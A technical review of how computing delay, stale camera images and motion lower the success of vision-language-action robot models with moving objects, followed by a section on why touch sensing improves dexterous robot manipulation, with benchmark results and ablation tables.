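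A continuous robot starts a new run as soon as the last one ends. A chunk then arrives every L steps and replaces the one before, which makes H equal to L. Putting L in place of H gives

(L − 1)/2 + L = (3L − 1)/2

For example, if a robot receives 20 commands a second, carries out five from each chunk and has a latency of 100 milliseconds, then H is 5 and L is 2. Average staleness is 4 steps, or 200 milliseconds, under synchronous and lazy execution, and 2.5 steps, or 125 milliseconds, under continuous execution. An object moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 2 cm in 200 milliseconds and 1.25 cm in 125. Continuous execution needs more computing because it runs the model ten times a second, compared with four times for lazy execution and about three for synchronous.

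Staleness is an average over commands, but a person who nudges the mug may care more about how long the robot takes to respond. Lu and colleagues calculated this response time for an event at a random moment. In the best case, the event comes just before a picture and affects the robot after one latency. The worst case is an event just after a picture, because the robot finishes the rest of that cycle and then waits for another run of the model. The table gives staleness and response time at 20 commands a second, with five commands per chunk for synchronous and lazy execution.

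| Latency | Average staleness, synchronous or lazy | Average staleness, continuous | Slowest reaction, synchronous | Slowest reaction, lazy | Slowest reaction, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 150 ms | 50 ms | 350 ms | 300 ms | 100 ms |
| 100 ms | 200 ms | 125 ms | 450 ms | 350 ms | 200 ms |
| 250 ms | 350 ms | 350 ms | 750 ms | 500 ms | 500 ms |

In the simulator that Wen and colleagues use, a chunk takes effect only at a whole control step, so the desktop card over WiFi and the H100 over 5G belong in the first row, the Jetson in the second and the distant data centre in the third.

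A shorter execution horizon can reduce staleness more than a faster model. Even with no latency, a robot that carries out five commands per chunk has an average staleness of 100 milliseconds, twice that of a continuous robot with 50 milliseconds of latency. The advantage of continuous execution shrinks as latency grows, and at 250 milliseconds the continuous robot also carries out five commands per chunk. Continuous execution also switches between chunks more often, and each switch can jerk the arm if the new plan doesn't match its current movement.

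None of these figures include camera or arm delays. With the delays Wu and colleagues measured, the 2 cm in the example becomes 2.7 cm, and with the delays Yang and colleagues measured, it becomes 4.4 cm.

### One picture has no speed

The previous section showed that a controller can make up for a steady delay by predicting, as long as it knows how the object is moving. Many VLAs lack this information because they receive only the current image from each camera. *Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* explains the consequence. A mug at rest and a mug sliding through the same position look practically the same in a single image, so the network can't reliably produce a different chunk for each, although the hand has to go to different places.

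When a model aims a chunk of actions at a moving mug's position in a single image, the actions fall further behind the mug at every step. If the mug moves at 0.1 metres per second and the robot executes 20 commands a second, the error grows by 5 mm with each step and reaches 25 mm after five, even if the model takes no time to run.

Adding a few earlier pictures takes little extra computing time. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a version of π0 that keeps its processed features from ten moments would need 58 milliseconds per run on the Jetson, compared with 53 for one moment. A hundred moments would more than double the time. Estimating speed from the pictures is harder. These models typically shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels. If the image covers a metre of table, a mug moving at 0.1 metres per second shifts by less than one pixel between frames at 30 frames a second, so the model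 needs pictures taken further apart in time. A camera on the robot's wrist adds another difficulty, because everything in its image moves whenever the hand does.

Ma and colleagues gave π0 the current frame and the one before it, so that it could judge the speed of a falling pen. The gripper caught the pen in all ten trials. This was an easy case for two frames because the camera didn't move, a pen that has fallen 30 cm travels about 8 cm between frames, and the model only had to decide when to close the gripper. Ma and colleagues say that a much simpler learning method would have worked as well. The test shows that a model with billions of parameters can run fast enough to catch a pen, but it is weak evidence of how well such a model judges motion in general.

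Training is part of the problem, since most demonstrations show stationary objects. *Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* tested fine-tuning on moving objects instead, using MoveBench, a simulated benchmark in which an arm picks up household objects and only their motion varies. After fine-tuning on MoveBench demonstrations, π0.5 picked up 80% of the stationary objects, 85% of those in the slowest steady motion and 34% of those in the fastest. Wen and colleagues point out that this simulator doesn't count the model's computing time, so slow computing can't explain the drop. Possible causes include the model's lack of information about an object's speed, the commands that the arm carries out between pictures, and the shorter time available for catching a fast object.

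Wen and colleagues found a more direct sign of static training. When π0.5 reached for targets moving away at speeds from almost zero to 0.2 metres per second, its hand approached at nearly the same speed each time.

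## What happens to success when objects move and the model is slow?

Delay can't cause a failure in the standard tests for robot models, because most simulators pause while the model computes. Even if they kept running, the objects in a static scene would stay where they are, so a slow model would only take longer. On LIBERO's static tasks, π0.5 succeeds 96.9% of the time. In *Reflex*, Chen, Zhang and Li (2026) trained the same model on six tasks in which things keep moving during the computation, such as catching a ball or picking a cube off a conveyor belt, and it succeeded 36.9% of the time.

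That drop doesn't show how much harm delay does, because the tasks and the skills they need also changed. A cleaner experiment would start with a task the model already does well, make only the target move, and then vary only the delay. Several groups have recently added movement to LIBERO for this purpose, and one result is *LIBERO-Dynamic* (2026). In the version that *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) describes, the target keeps moving at 0.06 metres per second while the model computes, even if the robot is standing still.

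### Four tasks with a moving target

The most thorough experiment of this kind is VLALagBench, by Wen and colleagues. It uses four LIBERO tasks and three openly available models, π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, each of which succeeds about 97% of the time in the original static scenes. In the release task, the robot drops a package of cream cheese into a moving basket. In the set-down task, it places a bowl on a moving plate. In the grasping task, it picks a bowl off a moving cabinet, and in the drawer task, it pulls open a drawer while the cabinet moves.

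Each target followed a closed, roughly elliptical path at a constant speed between 0.001 (almost stationary) and 0.2 metres per second. The robot received 20 commands a second and carried out five from each chunk. The experimenters added delays of 0 to 250 milliseconds in steps of 50 and ran each combination 200 times, which makes a success rate near 50% accurate to within about 7 percentage points. Waiting time didn't count against the limit of 600 commands per run, so a slow model couldn't fail just because its delays used up the limit.

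When π0.5 controlled a robot that paused during each computation, 200 milliseconds of delay changed its success rate on nearly stationary targets by only a few percentage points. With targets moving at 0.1 metres per second, 100 milliseconds of delay cut set-down success from 71.5% to 40.5% and grasping success from 86.5% to 74.0%. As the first section explained, this pattern indicates that delay is the cause.

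Movement also reduced success when there was no computing delay. π0.5 succeeded in 93% to 98.5% of runs with nearly stationary targets, depending on the task, and in 5% to 46% when targets moved at 0.2 metres per second. The age of the images within each chunk and the hand's fixed approach speed, both described in the previous section, help explain this drop.

### Old images and pauses

Delay does harm in two ways, and which matters more depends on the task. Acting on older images does the most harm in tasks that require precision. A bowl placed on the plate has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, while the basket's opening is 12.2 cm wide. A target moving at 0.1 metres per second covers 2 cm in 200 milliseconds, which uses up two thirds of the margin for the plate but matters little for the basket.

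A robot that waits for the model also has to pause. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, it moves for 250 milliseconds and then stands still for 200. These pauses lowered the hand's average approach speed in the release task by 34%, so the arm fell behind the basket. In the drawer task, the handle pulls away from the gripper during each pause.

Lazy asynchronous execution removes the pauses but leaves the images just as old, which let Wen and colleagues separate the two effects. In the release task at 0.1 metres per second with a 200-millisecond delay, switching to lazy execution raised π0.5's success from 48.5% to 81.5% and MolmoAct2's from 57% to 92%. Success in the drawer task recovered similarly, so most of the loss in those two tasks came from the pauses.

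Set-down and grasping need fresher images. With a plate moving at 0.125 metres per second, π0.5 succeeded in 51.5% of runs when it had no delay and carried out five commands per chunk, and in 70% when it had a 50-millisecond delay but replanned continuously. Continuous replanning did better despite the delay because the model's images were fresher. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, neither asynchronous mode consistently restored set-down or grasping success rates to the level without delay.

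Nearly all of the loss in success occurred while the robot was trying to pick up the moving object. Averaged over all speeds, a 200-millisecond delay with pauses cut π0.5's success at picking up the moving bowl from 85% to 73%. Once the robot held the bowl, it placed it on a stationary plate 91% of the time, compared with 94% without delay.

### Delay as extra speed

Because delay makes a task harder in much the same way as a faster target does, Wen and colleagues predict success with a formula that converts delay into extra speed. They measure success at each target speed v without delay, and call this curve S₀(v). Success with a delay is then approximately S₀(λv), where

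λ = 1 + a × (relative increase in staleness) + b × (waiting steps per command)

The coefficients a and b measure how strongly a given model responds to old images and to pauses on a given task. For example, a 100-millisecond delay with pauses raises average staleness from 100 to 200 milliseconds, a relative increase of 1, and makes the robot wait two steps for every five commands, or 0.4 per command. For π0.5 on set-down, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32, which gives λ ≈ 1.46. A plate moving at 0.1 metres per second is then as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 metres per second without delay.

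The table applies the formula to π0.5 with a 200-millisecond delay and a target moving at 0.1 metres per second, using the coefficients Wen and colleagues fitted.

| Task | a (old images) | b (pauses) | Equivalent speed with pauses | Equivalent speed without pauses (lazy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.16 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
| Set-down | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.19 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Grasping | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.15 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
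| Drawer | −0.03 | 1.41 | 0.21 m/s | 0.09 m/s |

Wen and colleagues fitted the formula to success rates at delays of 0, 100 and 200 milliseconds, then used it to predict success at 50, 150 and 250 milliseconds. The typical error was 5.7 percentage points for π0.5 and 7.8 for MolmoAct2. Random variation between runs would account for about 4 of the 5.7 points for π0.5.

Wen and colleagues also used the formula to choose settings for the four hardware set-ups in the previous section's table. With the best settings for each and a plate moving at 0.075 metres per second, π0.5 succeeded in 95% of simulated set-down runs with the delay of a nearby desktop card, 84.5% with that of the Jetson on the robot, and 41.5% with that of the distant data centre. For the H100 over 5G, they assumed that several robots share the chip and that it runs the model only five times a second for each, which lowered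 success to 82%.

The formula is less accurate at the extremes. With a delay of 250 milliseconds and the plate moving at 0.2 metres per second, the robot that paused succeeded in 19% of runs and the two asynchronous modes in about 7%, although the formula gives the pausing robot a slight disadvantage. Asynchronous execution also did worse at this delay in the release task, where the target was nearly still. Its success fell from 93% to 76%, while the pausing robot stayed at 91%. The asynchronous robot skips the start of each chunk and carries out the sixth to tenth commands, which were probably less accurate than the first five.

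### The test on a real arm

Wen and colleagues ran MolmoAct2 on an SO-101, a small robot arm with an open design. A motor used a transparent wire to pull an object 30 cm in a straight line at 2 or 5 cm per second. The object was either a bag or case that the arm had to pick up, or a bowl or plate that it had to drop the bag onto. One run of the model took 209 milliseconds, and the experimenters held back its action chunks to bring the total delay to 267, 367 or 467 milliseconds.

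With stationary objects, the arm succeeded every time at every delay. With a small bag moving at 2 cm per second, it succeeded in three of five runs at the shortest delay and in none at the longest. At the shortest delay, it dropped the bag into a bowl moving at 5 cm per second in two of five runs with pauses, four of five with lazy execution and all five with continuous execution.

The results agree with the simulations, but five runs per setting is too few to settle any one comparison. If pausing and continuous execution were equally good, a difference as large as two successes versus five would appear by chance about one time in six.

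### Failures that delay doesn't explain

In LIBERO's original layouts, the plate or basket is always in about the same place. VLALagBench starts it at different points along its path, and this alone reduced success for some models. With nearly stationary targets and no delay, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 98% of grasping runs but only 52% of release runs, 56% of set-down runs and 69.5% of drawer runs. π0.5 stayed above 92% on all four tasks.

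A model that can't find a basket in an unfamiliar place won't benefit from faster feedback. In the release task, switching to lazy execution raised GR00T's success only from 30% to 32%, while the other two models gained more than 30 points. The formula also doesn't work for GR00T. The fitted value of a on set-down is −1, which would mean that older images make the task easier.

MolmoAct2 set the bowl down successfully in 74% of runs when the plate was nearly stationary and in all runs when the plate moved at 0.025 metres per second. It tended to leave the bowl on the plate's rim and stop, and the moving plate then dragged the bowl into place.

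VLALagBench is meant to measure how much delay harms a skill the model already has, so Wen and colleagues rejected most existing benchmarks. π0.5 averages 16.9% success on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and 28% on RoboLab, another household benchmark. The objects in these scenes don't move by themselves, so delay can't have caused the failures.

### A model trained on moving objects

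Unlike the three models in VLALagBench, the model that Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained in *DynamicVLA* learned from moving targets. People can't reliably teleoperate a robot to catch fast objects, so the team wrote a program that controls a simulated arm, using each object's true position and speed to aim at where the object will be. The program produced 200,000 recordings with 206 objects, most of them moving at 0.15 to 0.75 metres per second. It produced another 2,000 on real robots, using positions and speeds estimated from camera images. The recordings and accompanying tests form the Dynamic Object Manipulation (DOM) benchmark.

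DynamicVLA is a small model, with 0.4 billion parameters, and receives two images from each camera, taken 80 milliseconds apart. One run takes 226 milliseconds on an RTX A6000 graphics card, several times longer than an optimised π0.5 takes on a desktop card. In 226 milliseconds, an object moving at half a metre per second travels 11 cm.

To handle this delay, DynamicVLA replans continuously and skips outdated commands, like the continuous mode in the previous section. At 25 commands a second, the 226-millisecond delay lasts about six steps, so the robot throws away the first six of each chunk's 20 commands. The remaining 14 easily last until the next chunk arrives six steps later. If the robot started with the first command, its hand would follow the right path about a quarter of a second late.

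Skipping puts the commands at the right time, but the seventh command is still based on an image from about 240 milliseconds earlier, so it is right only if the model correctly predicted the object's movement.

Xie and colleagues compared DynamicVLA with nine other models that they had fine-tuned on the same data. Each model ran 1,800 simulated trials, 200 in each of nine categories. DynamicVLA succeeded in 47.1%, the best of the others in 13.6% and π0.5 in 11.1%. DynamicVLA succeeded in 65% of trials when objects moved faster than any in its training or slid on unusually slippery or rough surfaces, but in only 26.5% when the experimenters pushed or knocked the object during the trial. Three of the other models reached 20% in that category, and with 200 trials each, the gap could be chance. The theory of delay predicts a low success rate for pushes that happen after the picture.

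To find out where the gain came from, Xie and colleagues removed parts of the system.

| Version of DynamicVLA | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 47.1% |
| Keeps outdated commands | 39.7% |
| Pauses between chunks | 36.1% |
| Pauses and keeps outdated commands | 30.3% |
| Complete system with a slower image encoder (523 ms per run) | 28.9% |
| Complete system with only the current image | 38.2% |

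The version that paused and kept outdated commands still succeeded more than twice as often as the best competitor, so handling the delay well accounts for about half of the gap between 13.6% and 47.1%. The second image explains some of the rest, and training may explain more. DynamicVLA trained on DOM recordings for ten days on 32 graphics cards, while the competitors followed their developers' usual training recipes. Making SmolVLA, another small model, replan continuously and discard outdated commands doubled its success from 12.7% to 25.6%. The same change raised π0.5 from 11.1% to 15.9%. Xie and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to π0.5's longer run time.

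The evidence on delay itself is mixed. Processing the images with more of the language model's layers raised the run time from 226 to 317 milliseconds, and success rose slightly, to 48.4%. With all the layers, the run time reached 373 milliseconds and success fell to 42.1%. In another test, delaying each chunk of commands by an extra 80 or 160 milliseconds left the success rate and completion time unchanged to two decimal places, while an extra 320 milliseconds lowered success to 41.9%. The proposed explanation is that a delay does no harm as long as the robot doesn't run out of commands. But a longer delay means older images, which should change at least a few results in 1,800 trials, so the identical figures make this test hard to trust.

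They also ran 16 tasks on two kinds of real arm, with 60 trials per task for each model. A second arm set each object moving at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 metres per second. Tasks included putting a rolling coffee can into a box and catching a ball that had bounced off a container. DynamicVLA did considerably better than π0.5, SmolVLA and VLASH, a method for asynchronous control. Instructions that refer to motion, such as "place the slower ball into the paper bowl", remained hard for it. Xie and colleagues left out further pushes in the real trials because they couldn't make them equally strong for every model.

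### DynamicVLA in other tests

Wen and colleagues tested the published DynamicVLA model on two tasks in Isaac Sim, the simulator it was trained in. The robot had to drop a can into a moving box or pick a moving can off an invisible carrier. With no delay, its success at picking up the can fell to 50% at 0.08 metres per second, although the objects in its training had moved at 0.15 or more. With a 240-millisecond delay and pauses, success fell to 50% at 0.047 metres per second. In the box task, the delay and pauses lowered the speed at which success halved from 0.21 to 0.13 metres per second.

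DynamicVLA also made large, unnecessary movements. Even when the can was almost still, the hand typically swung 40 cm to the side before picking it up, as if to intercept something fast. In most settings, the hand's path was more than 2.5 times the direct distance in at least 86.5% of the runs in which it lifted the can. π0.5's path was that long in at most 0.5% of release runs with a nearly stationary target. DynamicVLA still usually succeeded with a nearly stationary can within the limit of 750 commands, or 30 seconds. But Wen and colleagues conclude that it doesn't adapt to new set-ups, so they used it only as a cross-check.

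DynamicVLA also did poorly on MoveBench, the simulated pick-up benchmark from *Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness*. After fine-tuning, it succeeded in 44.9% of trials, compared with 56.9% for π0.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DynamicVLA because the simulator pauses during each computation, which removes the problem that its timing method solves. DynamicVLA also succeeded with only 70% of stationary objects, compared with 81% for SmolVLA. *Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* attributes this to replanning too often, every two commands, but that explanation doesn't fit its own data, since the same model picked up only 51% of stationary objects when it replanned every ten commands.

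Together, these tests suggest that training on moving objects helps a lot with movements like those in the training data, but can make a model worse at ordinary ones.

### Faster runs or better prediction

The *Reflex* experiments are a rare comparison between speeding a model up and teaching it about motion. Chen and colleagues started from a one-billion-parameter model that took 82 milliseconds per run and picked a cube off a conveyor belt in 36.8% of trials. Training it to predict a numerical summary of the next eight camera images along with its commands raised success to 62.8% and added only a millisecond to the run time. Giving the model two successive images instead of one raised success to 71.7%, even though the run time grew to 125 milliseconds. They then optimised the software, which cut the run time to 65 milliseconds, and success rose to 73.8%.

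The last step gained 2.1 points, less than the typical variation of 4.1 points between training runs, so it is weak evidence for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that reducing delay is particularly important. In this task, predicting motion helped far more than computing faster, and the conveyor belt's steady speed made its motion easier to predict.

Success rates differed greatly among the six tasks, which the average doesn't show. Nearly every model hit almost all the targets in a whack-a-mole game, but none caught more than 7.3% of the balls in the simulated catching task or fitted a peg into a rotating socket more than 18.4% of the time. On a real arm, the researchers' improved model picked up the conveyor object in 16 of 20 attempts, against 2 for SmolVLA, and caught an average of 6.7 of 10 balls, against 3.8.

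### What steady targets leave out

Success on MoveBench depends heavily on how the objects move. The benchmark has stationary objects and three families of moving ones. One family slides steadily at 1 to 8 cm per second (results in the previous section). When objects started slowly and sped up, π0.5 succeeded in 58% of trials at the gentlest acceleration and 29% at the strongest. GR00T N1.6, an earlier version of Nvidia's model, picked up 88% of the stationary objects but only 11% of the most gently accelerating ones.

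*Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* concludes that the kind of motion matters more than the speed. The benchmark doesn't fully separate the two, because even the gentlest acceleration would speed an object up from 2–3 cm/s to 6–9 cm/s within two seconds, about as fast as the fastest objects moving at constant speed.

Irregular motion was not always harder. π0.5 succeeded in 54% of trials with objects that moved at 5 cm per second and changed direction at random about every quarter to half second. Its success rate was 48% with objects that kept stopping and starting, and 60% with objects that jumped to a new place twice. An object that changes direction often is unpredictable, but it also stays closer to its position in the last camera image.

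A further test suggests that missing information about objects' speed is one cause of these failures. Success on moving objects rose from 54.3% to 72.9% when a simple correction used each object's true velocity from the simulator to adjust π0.5's commands, even though the model ran no faster. The correction didn't help with objects that jumped.

Simulated tests with steadily moving targets also leave out part of the delay on a real robot. The simulated camera and arm respond at once, while the real ones measured in the previous section added between 66 and 238 milliseconds. If that lag has the same effect as an older image, then by the formula of Wen and colleagues, a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second would be roughly as hard for the slower robot to hit as one moving at 0.18 metres per second in the simulator, even if the model ran instantly. The simulated delay is also the same on every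 run, whereas a real one varies with the network and the computer's load.

Finally, the simulated plates and baskets in VLALagBench follow their paths whatever the robot does, so a plate continues along its ellipse even when the robot bumps it. A real plate would slide or tip, and the robot would have to react to a movement it had just caused.

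## Why does skilled handling need touch?

When you hold a glass of water, you squeeze it only slightly harder than you need to. An object between finger and thumb stays in place as long as

load < friction coefficient × grip force

According to the review *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction*, an object held between two digits won't slip if the grip force, the total force with which they press, is at least the load divided by the friction coefficient. The load is the force that drags the object along the skin, usually its weight. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons, so with a friction coefficient of 0.5 the digits must press with at least 6 newtons, or 3 each. According to *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage*, people stay only 10% to 20% above the minimum. Squeezing much harder would tire the muscles, crush fragile things and make it difficult to turn the object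 in the hand.

With so small a margin, people have to notice a slip before the whole object moves, and they can because part of the skin touching it starts to slide first. Delhaye, Jarocka and colleagues (2021) slid a transparent surface across people's fingertips while filming the skin and recording from single nerve fibres. Every fibre responded to slips. In *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, people held an object still while its surface became more slippery. They tightened their grip even though the object had not moved, so a camera aimed at it would have shown no movement.

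The response is also quick. In the 1980s, physiologists Roland Johansson and Göran Westling found that the grip tightens roughly 60 to 80 milliseconds after a slip begins. *Biomimetic Strategies of Slip Sensing, Perception, and Protection in Prosthetic Hand Grasp* describes a fast spinal reflex, followed by a slower reflex that also involves the brain and then a deliberate reaction. By comparison, the people in the second section who balanced sticks by eye took 230 to 270 milliseconds to react.

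If the grip on the glass is 10% too weak, friction carries nine tenths of the weight, and the glass slides down with a tenth of the acceleration of free fall. It slides about 3 millimetres in 75 milliseconds and about 3 centimetres in 250 milliseconds. The arm in the first section bases some actions on an image 580 milliseconds old. In that time the glass would slide 16 centimetres, so the robot would have dropped it. Real distances are usually longer, because friction tends to fall once sliding starts.

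The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025), in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, describes two videos from Johansson's laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, gives up on one that has fallen on the table, fumbles with another, and lights it after about four times as long. She could still see everything and feel with the rest of her hand and her muscles, but she had lost the signal from her fingertips, each of which has about 1,000 of the hand's 17,000 pressure receptors. This is one person and one task, but *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage* also cites experiments in which anaesthesia drastically worsened dexterity and grip control. She did eventually light the match, so sight can partly replace touch, though slowly and with many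 failed attempts.

### What a camera misses

A photograph of a finger resting on a hard object looks the same whether the finger presses with 1 newton or 5. This matters for robots because most robot hands receive target angles for their joints, and a finger presses harder the further its target lies inside the object. If the fingertip has a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a target 2 millimetres too deep adds 4 newtons, which is more than the 3 newtons each digit needs to hold the glass. An error of 2 millimetres is small for a model that works from camera images.

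Cameras have trouble detecting the start of a slip and seeing anything the fingers cover. When a robot twists a bottle cap, the cap may be turning or the fingers may be sliding around it, and the hand blocks most of the view needed to tell which. *OpenTouch*, a project that pairs first-person video with touch readings from the whole hand, gives the example of double-clicking a button with the middle finger, which even finger-tracking equipment can miss.

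Touch isn't necessary for every task. A towel visibly folds and stretches when a gripper pulls it, so a camera can measure much of what a finger would feel. The experiments below mostly use tasks that researchers chose because contact is hard to see, so their results are weak evidence about the many tasks where contact is easy to see.

### T-Rex

First-person video is the largest source of data about how people use their hands, but it doesn't record touch. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *T-Rex*, therefore trained a model in three stages. First, it learned to predict hand and arm movements from 22,889 hours of such video. It then learned from 100 hours of teleoperated robot recordings with touch, which pair 207 household objects with 22 basic movements, such as pressing, wiping and twisting, wherever the combination makes sense. Finally, it learned from about 100 demonstrations of each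 test task.

The robot has two arms with five-fingered hands made by Sharpa. Each hand has 22 joints, and a sensor in each fingertip measures force and twist and maps how the soft surface deforms.

T-Rex produces actions in chunks of 16 by denoising, like the models in the first section, but it divides the ten denoising steps between two networks. A large network runs the first six steps once per chunk, using the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network finishes the denoising four times per chunk, at the start and after every fourth action, using the large network's stored results and the latest touch readings. If the robot carries out 30 commands a second, the rate of the recordings, a chunk lasts about half a second and new touch readings alter it every 133 milliseconds. The images get older during the chunk, so Niu and colleagues trained the small network on touch readings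 from up to 12 steps after the image. In *T-WLA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement, in which touch corrects the chunk between camera updates.

Niu and colleagues tested T-Rex, a model with touch input, on 12 tasks, such as turning a page, moving an egg between trays and opening a padlock with a key, with 16 trials per task. It scored 65% on average. The next best model, EgoScale, a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 without touch input, scored 35%, and π0.5 scored 17%. Three other models with touch input scored between 3% and 15%. When the researchers also gave π0.5 the force readings, its score fell to 6%.

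These scores include partial credit, so 65% isn't the share of trials in which the robot completed the task. In the lightbulb task, the robot earns 40% for picking up the bulb, passing it to the other hand and steadying the socket, before it has turned the bulb. T-Rex averaged 35% on this task. Its best score was 96%, for turning a page.

The gap between T-Rex and the other models has several possible causes. T-Rex had 100 hours of experience with this robot, while the others had only the demonstrations of the test tasks. Better evidence about touch comes from tests on six of the 12 tasks, in which Niu and colleagues removed one part of T-Rex at a time.

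| Version | Average score on six tasks |
|---|---|
| Complete T-Rex | 65% |
| Touch not refreshed on its own faster schedule | 60% |
| No touch input | 42% |
| Human video, but not the 100 hours of robot data | 45% |
| The 100 hours of robot data, but no human video | 34% |
| Neither | 18% |
| EgoScale, for comparison | 36% |

Without touch, T-Rex was only about six points better than EgoScale, so touch accounts for most of its lead. Refreshing touch quickly added five points, which is about as much as chance could produce in 96 trials per version, although the score improved on all six tasks. Most of the benefit came from having touch at all, which fits the argument of *Wrench-ACT* in the first section that a policy above a fast torque loop can be fairly slow. These tasks don't test that argument very hard, though, because the robot handles still objects at its own pace and nobody knocks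 them or makes them slippery during a trial.

Some of the remaining failures involve force. The robot squeezed out too much toothpaste, let a key slip from its fingers, and pushed unevenly on a card while sliding it out of a sleeve. Others involve position. A bulb hit the base of the lamp, an egg missed its place in the tray, and a thumb that was too low opened two boxes at once. Better touch probably wouldn't have prevented the position errors, since they began before the contact that went wrong or had nothing to do with grip. Niu and colleagues blame the egg's misplacement on errors that build up when a robot copies demonstrations.

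They also name the hardware as a limit, because the sensors distort, their calibration differs from one device to the next, and the palms have no dense touch sensing. *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (2025) presents a hand with better coverage, with sensors over 70% of its surface that can resolve details of a tenth of a millimetre.

### Why raw touch can make a robot worse

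π0.5 did worse when Niu and colleagues added 60 numbers, six from each fingertip, to the joint positions that the model normally receives. The model had never seen such numbers in pretraining and had only 100 demonstrations of each task from which to learn what they mean.

The largest test of this problem so far is *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (Han, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Touch sensors differ far more than cameras do. Some measure how pressure changes electrical resistance, others detect how a magnetic field changes when a soft skin deforms, and others film the inside of a soft fingertip. One of the gloves used in the study reads nine points on each fingertip, while the Sharpa hand produces an image of 240 by 240 points. A model trained on one sensor can't interpret another's readings, so nobody had been able to pool enough data.

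LingBot-Touch is a small network that converts readings from three kinds of touch sensor into the same kind of features. It maps each sensing point to its position on a standard fingertip. During training, it hides most of the points and learns to predict their features from the rest, which requires no labels. The training data total 4,983 hours, two thirds from people wearing touch-sensitive gloves and the rest from teleoperated robot hands.

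Han and colleagues then froze the network and connected it to four robot policies, one of them T-Rex. They compared each policy with one version that had no touch and another that received the raw readings. They chose 26 tasks in which touch matters, including closing a zipper, uncapping a pen and sorting objects by stiffness. Each policy trained on 200 demonstrations per task, or 500 if the task needed both hands, and had 20 trials.

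| Policy | No touch | Raw touch readings | LingBot-Touch features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy (no large pretrained backbone) | 22% | 29% | 36% |
| π0.5 | 48% | 55% | 70% |
| LingBot-VLA | 48% | 56% | 73% |
| T-Rex | 45% | 57% | 69% |

The raw readings helped on average, but at most half as much as the converted ones, and they lowered the score in 22 of the 104 combinations of task and policy. LingBot-VLA's score fell from 65% to 29% at moving an egg, and π0.5's fell from 39% to 15% at closing a zipper. Han and colleagues think that a policy can't learn to interpret such a signal from 200 demonstrations, and that trying to do so interferes with its use of existing inputs. The converted features helped most when the policy needed information that a camera can't capture, such as whether the zipper's slider has engaged. They raised LingBot-VLA's score on the zipper task from 11% to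 55%.

Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, so comparisons within one laboratory are safer. π0.5 without touch scored 56% at dealing a card from a deck in Han and colleagues' tests, but 9% in Niu and colleagues' tests. Han's group gave it twice as many demonstrations, and differences in set-up and scoring probably explain some of the remaining gap.

Raw touch data does not always hurt performance, either. In *LeFlexiTac*, Tao, He and colleagues (2026) added touch sensors to a cheap arm with a simple gripper and report higher success on contact-heavy tasks with four policies, including π0.5. This may be because a gripper produces far fewer contacts to interpret than two five-fingered hands, but nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

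Shared touch models improve with more training data. LingBot-VLA scored 56% on five tasks without touch, 70% with LingBot-Touch features trained on 1,000 hours of data, and 82% with features trained on 5,000 hours, though the last thousand hours added less than a point. Other groups have built similar models, and the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) calls transfer between sensors "feasible but far from solved". One of the models it covers, FTP-1, was trained on about 3,000 hours of data from 21 sensors. When Han and colleagues put FTP-1's touch network into LingBot-VLA, the overall score on the same five tasks rose to 68%, but the scores on two of them fell.

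### Predicting contact

Johansson and the neuroscientist Randall Flanagan argued in 2009 that people predict the touch signals each stage of a task should produce, and correct the movement when the signals differ. In *ViTacFormer*, Heng, Geng and colleagues built a policy that does something similar. It predicts its next touch readings from the cameras, joints and current touch, then uses the prediction to choose its actions. For the first three quarters of training, it receives the true future readings instead of its predictions, because its early predictions are too inaccurate to learn from.

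ViTacFormer, a policy built on ACT, was tested on four tasks, with 50 demonstrations and ten trials for each. When inserting a peg with half a millimetre of clearance, ACT succeeded in four trials without touch and six with raw touch readings, while ViTacFormer succeeded in all ten. ViTacFormer also twisted off a cap in all ten trials, and succeeded in nine each at wiping a vase and turning a page. In a longer task, making a hamburger in 11 stages over two and a half minutes, it finished without help in 70% of attempts. ACT finished in 10% with touch and never without it.

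ViTacFormer does all this while running ten times a second, which again suggests that touch matters more than a very fast policy. But when Niu and colleagues used it for comparison, it averaged 3%. It scored 9% at turning a page, which it had done nine times out of ten in the laboratory that developed it. Niu and colleagues trained it on twice as many demonstrations as the original developers had, but on harder tasks and with their own version of the hardware, and they note that small policies trained from scratch did badly throughout their tests. Either the method depends on careful tuning, or its good results on four tasks are a poor guide to how it will do on others.

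Turning an object within one hand depends even more on contact, since the fingers have to let go and regrip without dropping it. Han and colleagues also trained simulated hands by reinforcement learning on 12 tasks, some of which involve turning an object in the hand. The average success rate was 21% without touch and 69% with LingBot-Touch features. Without touch, the hand never succeeded at balancing a ball. It averaged 32% at pen spinning without touch, but the spread across the three training runs implies that one run learned the task almost perfectly and two failed completely. Touch made learning to spin a pen reliable, though it wasn't strictly necessary.

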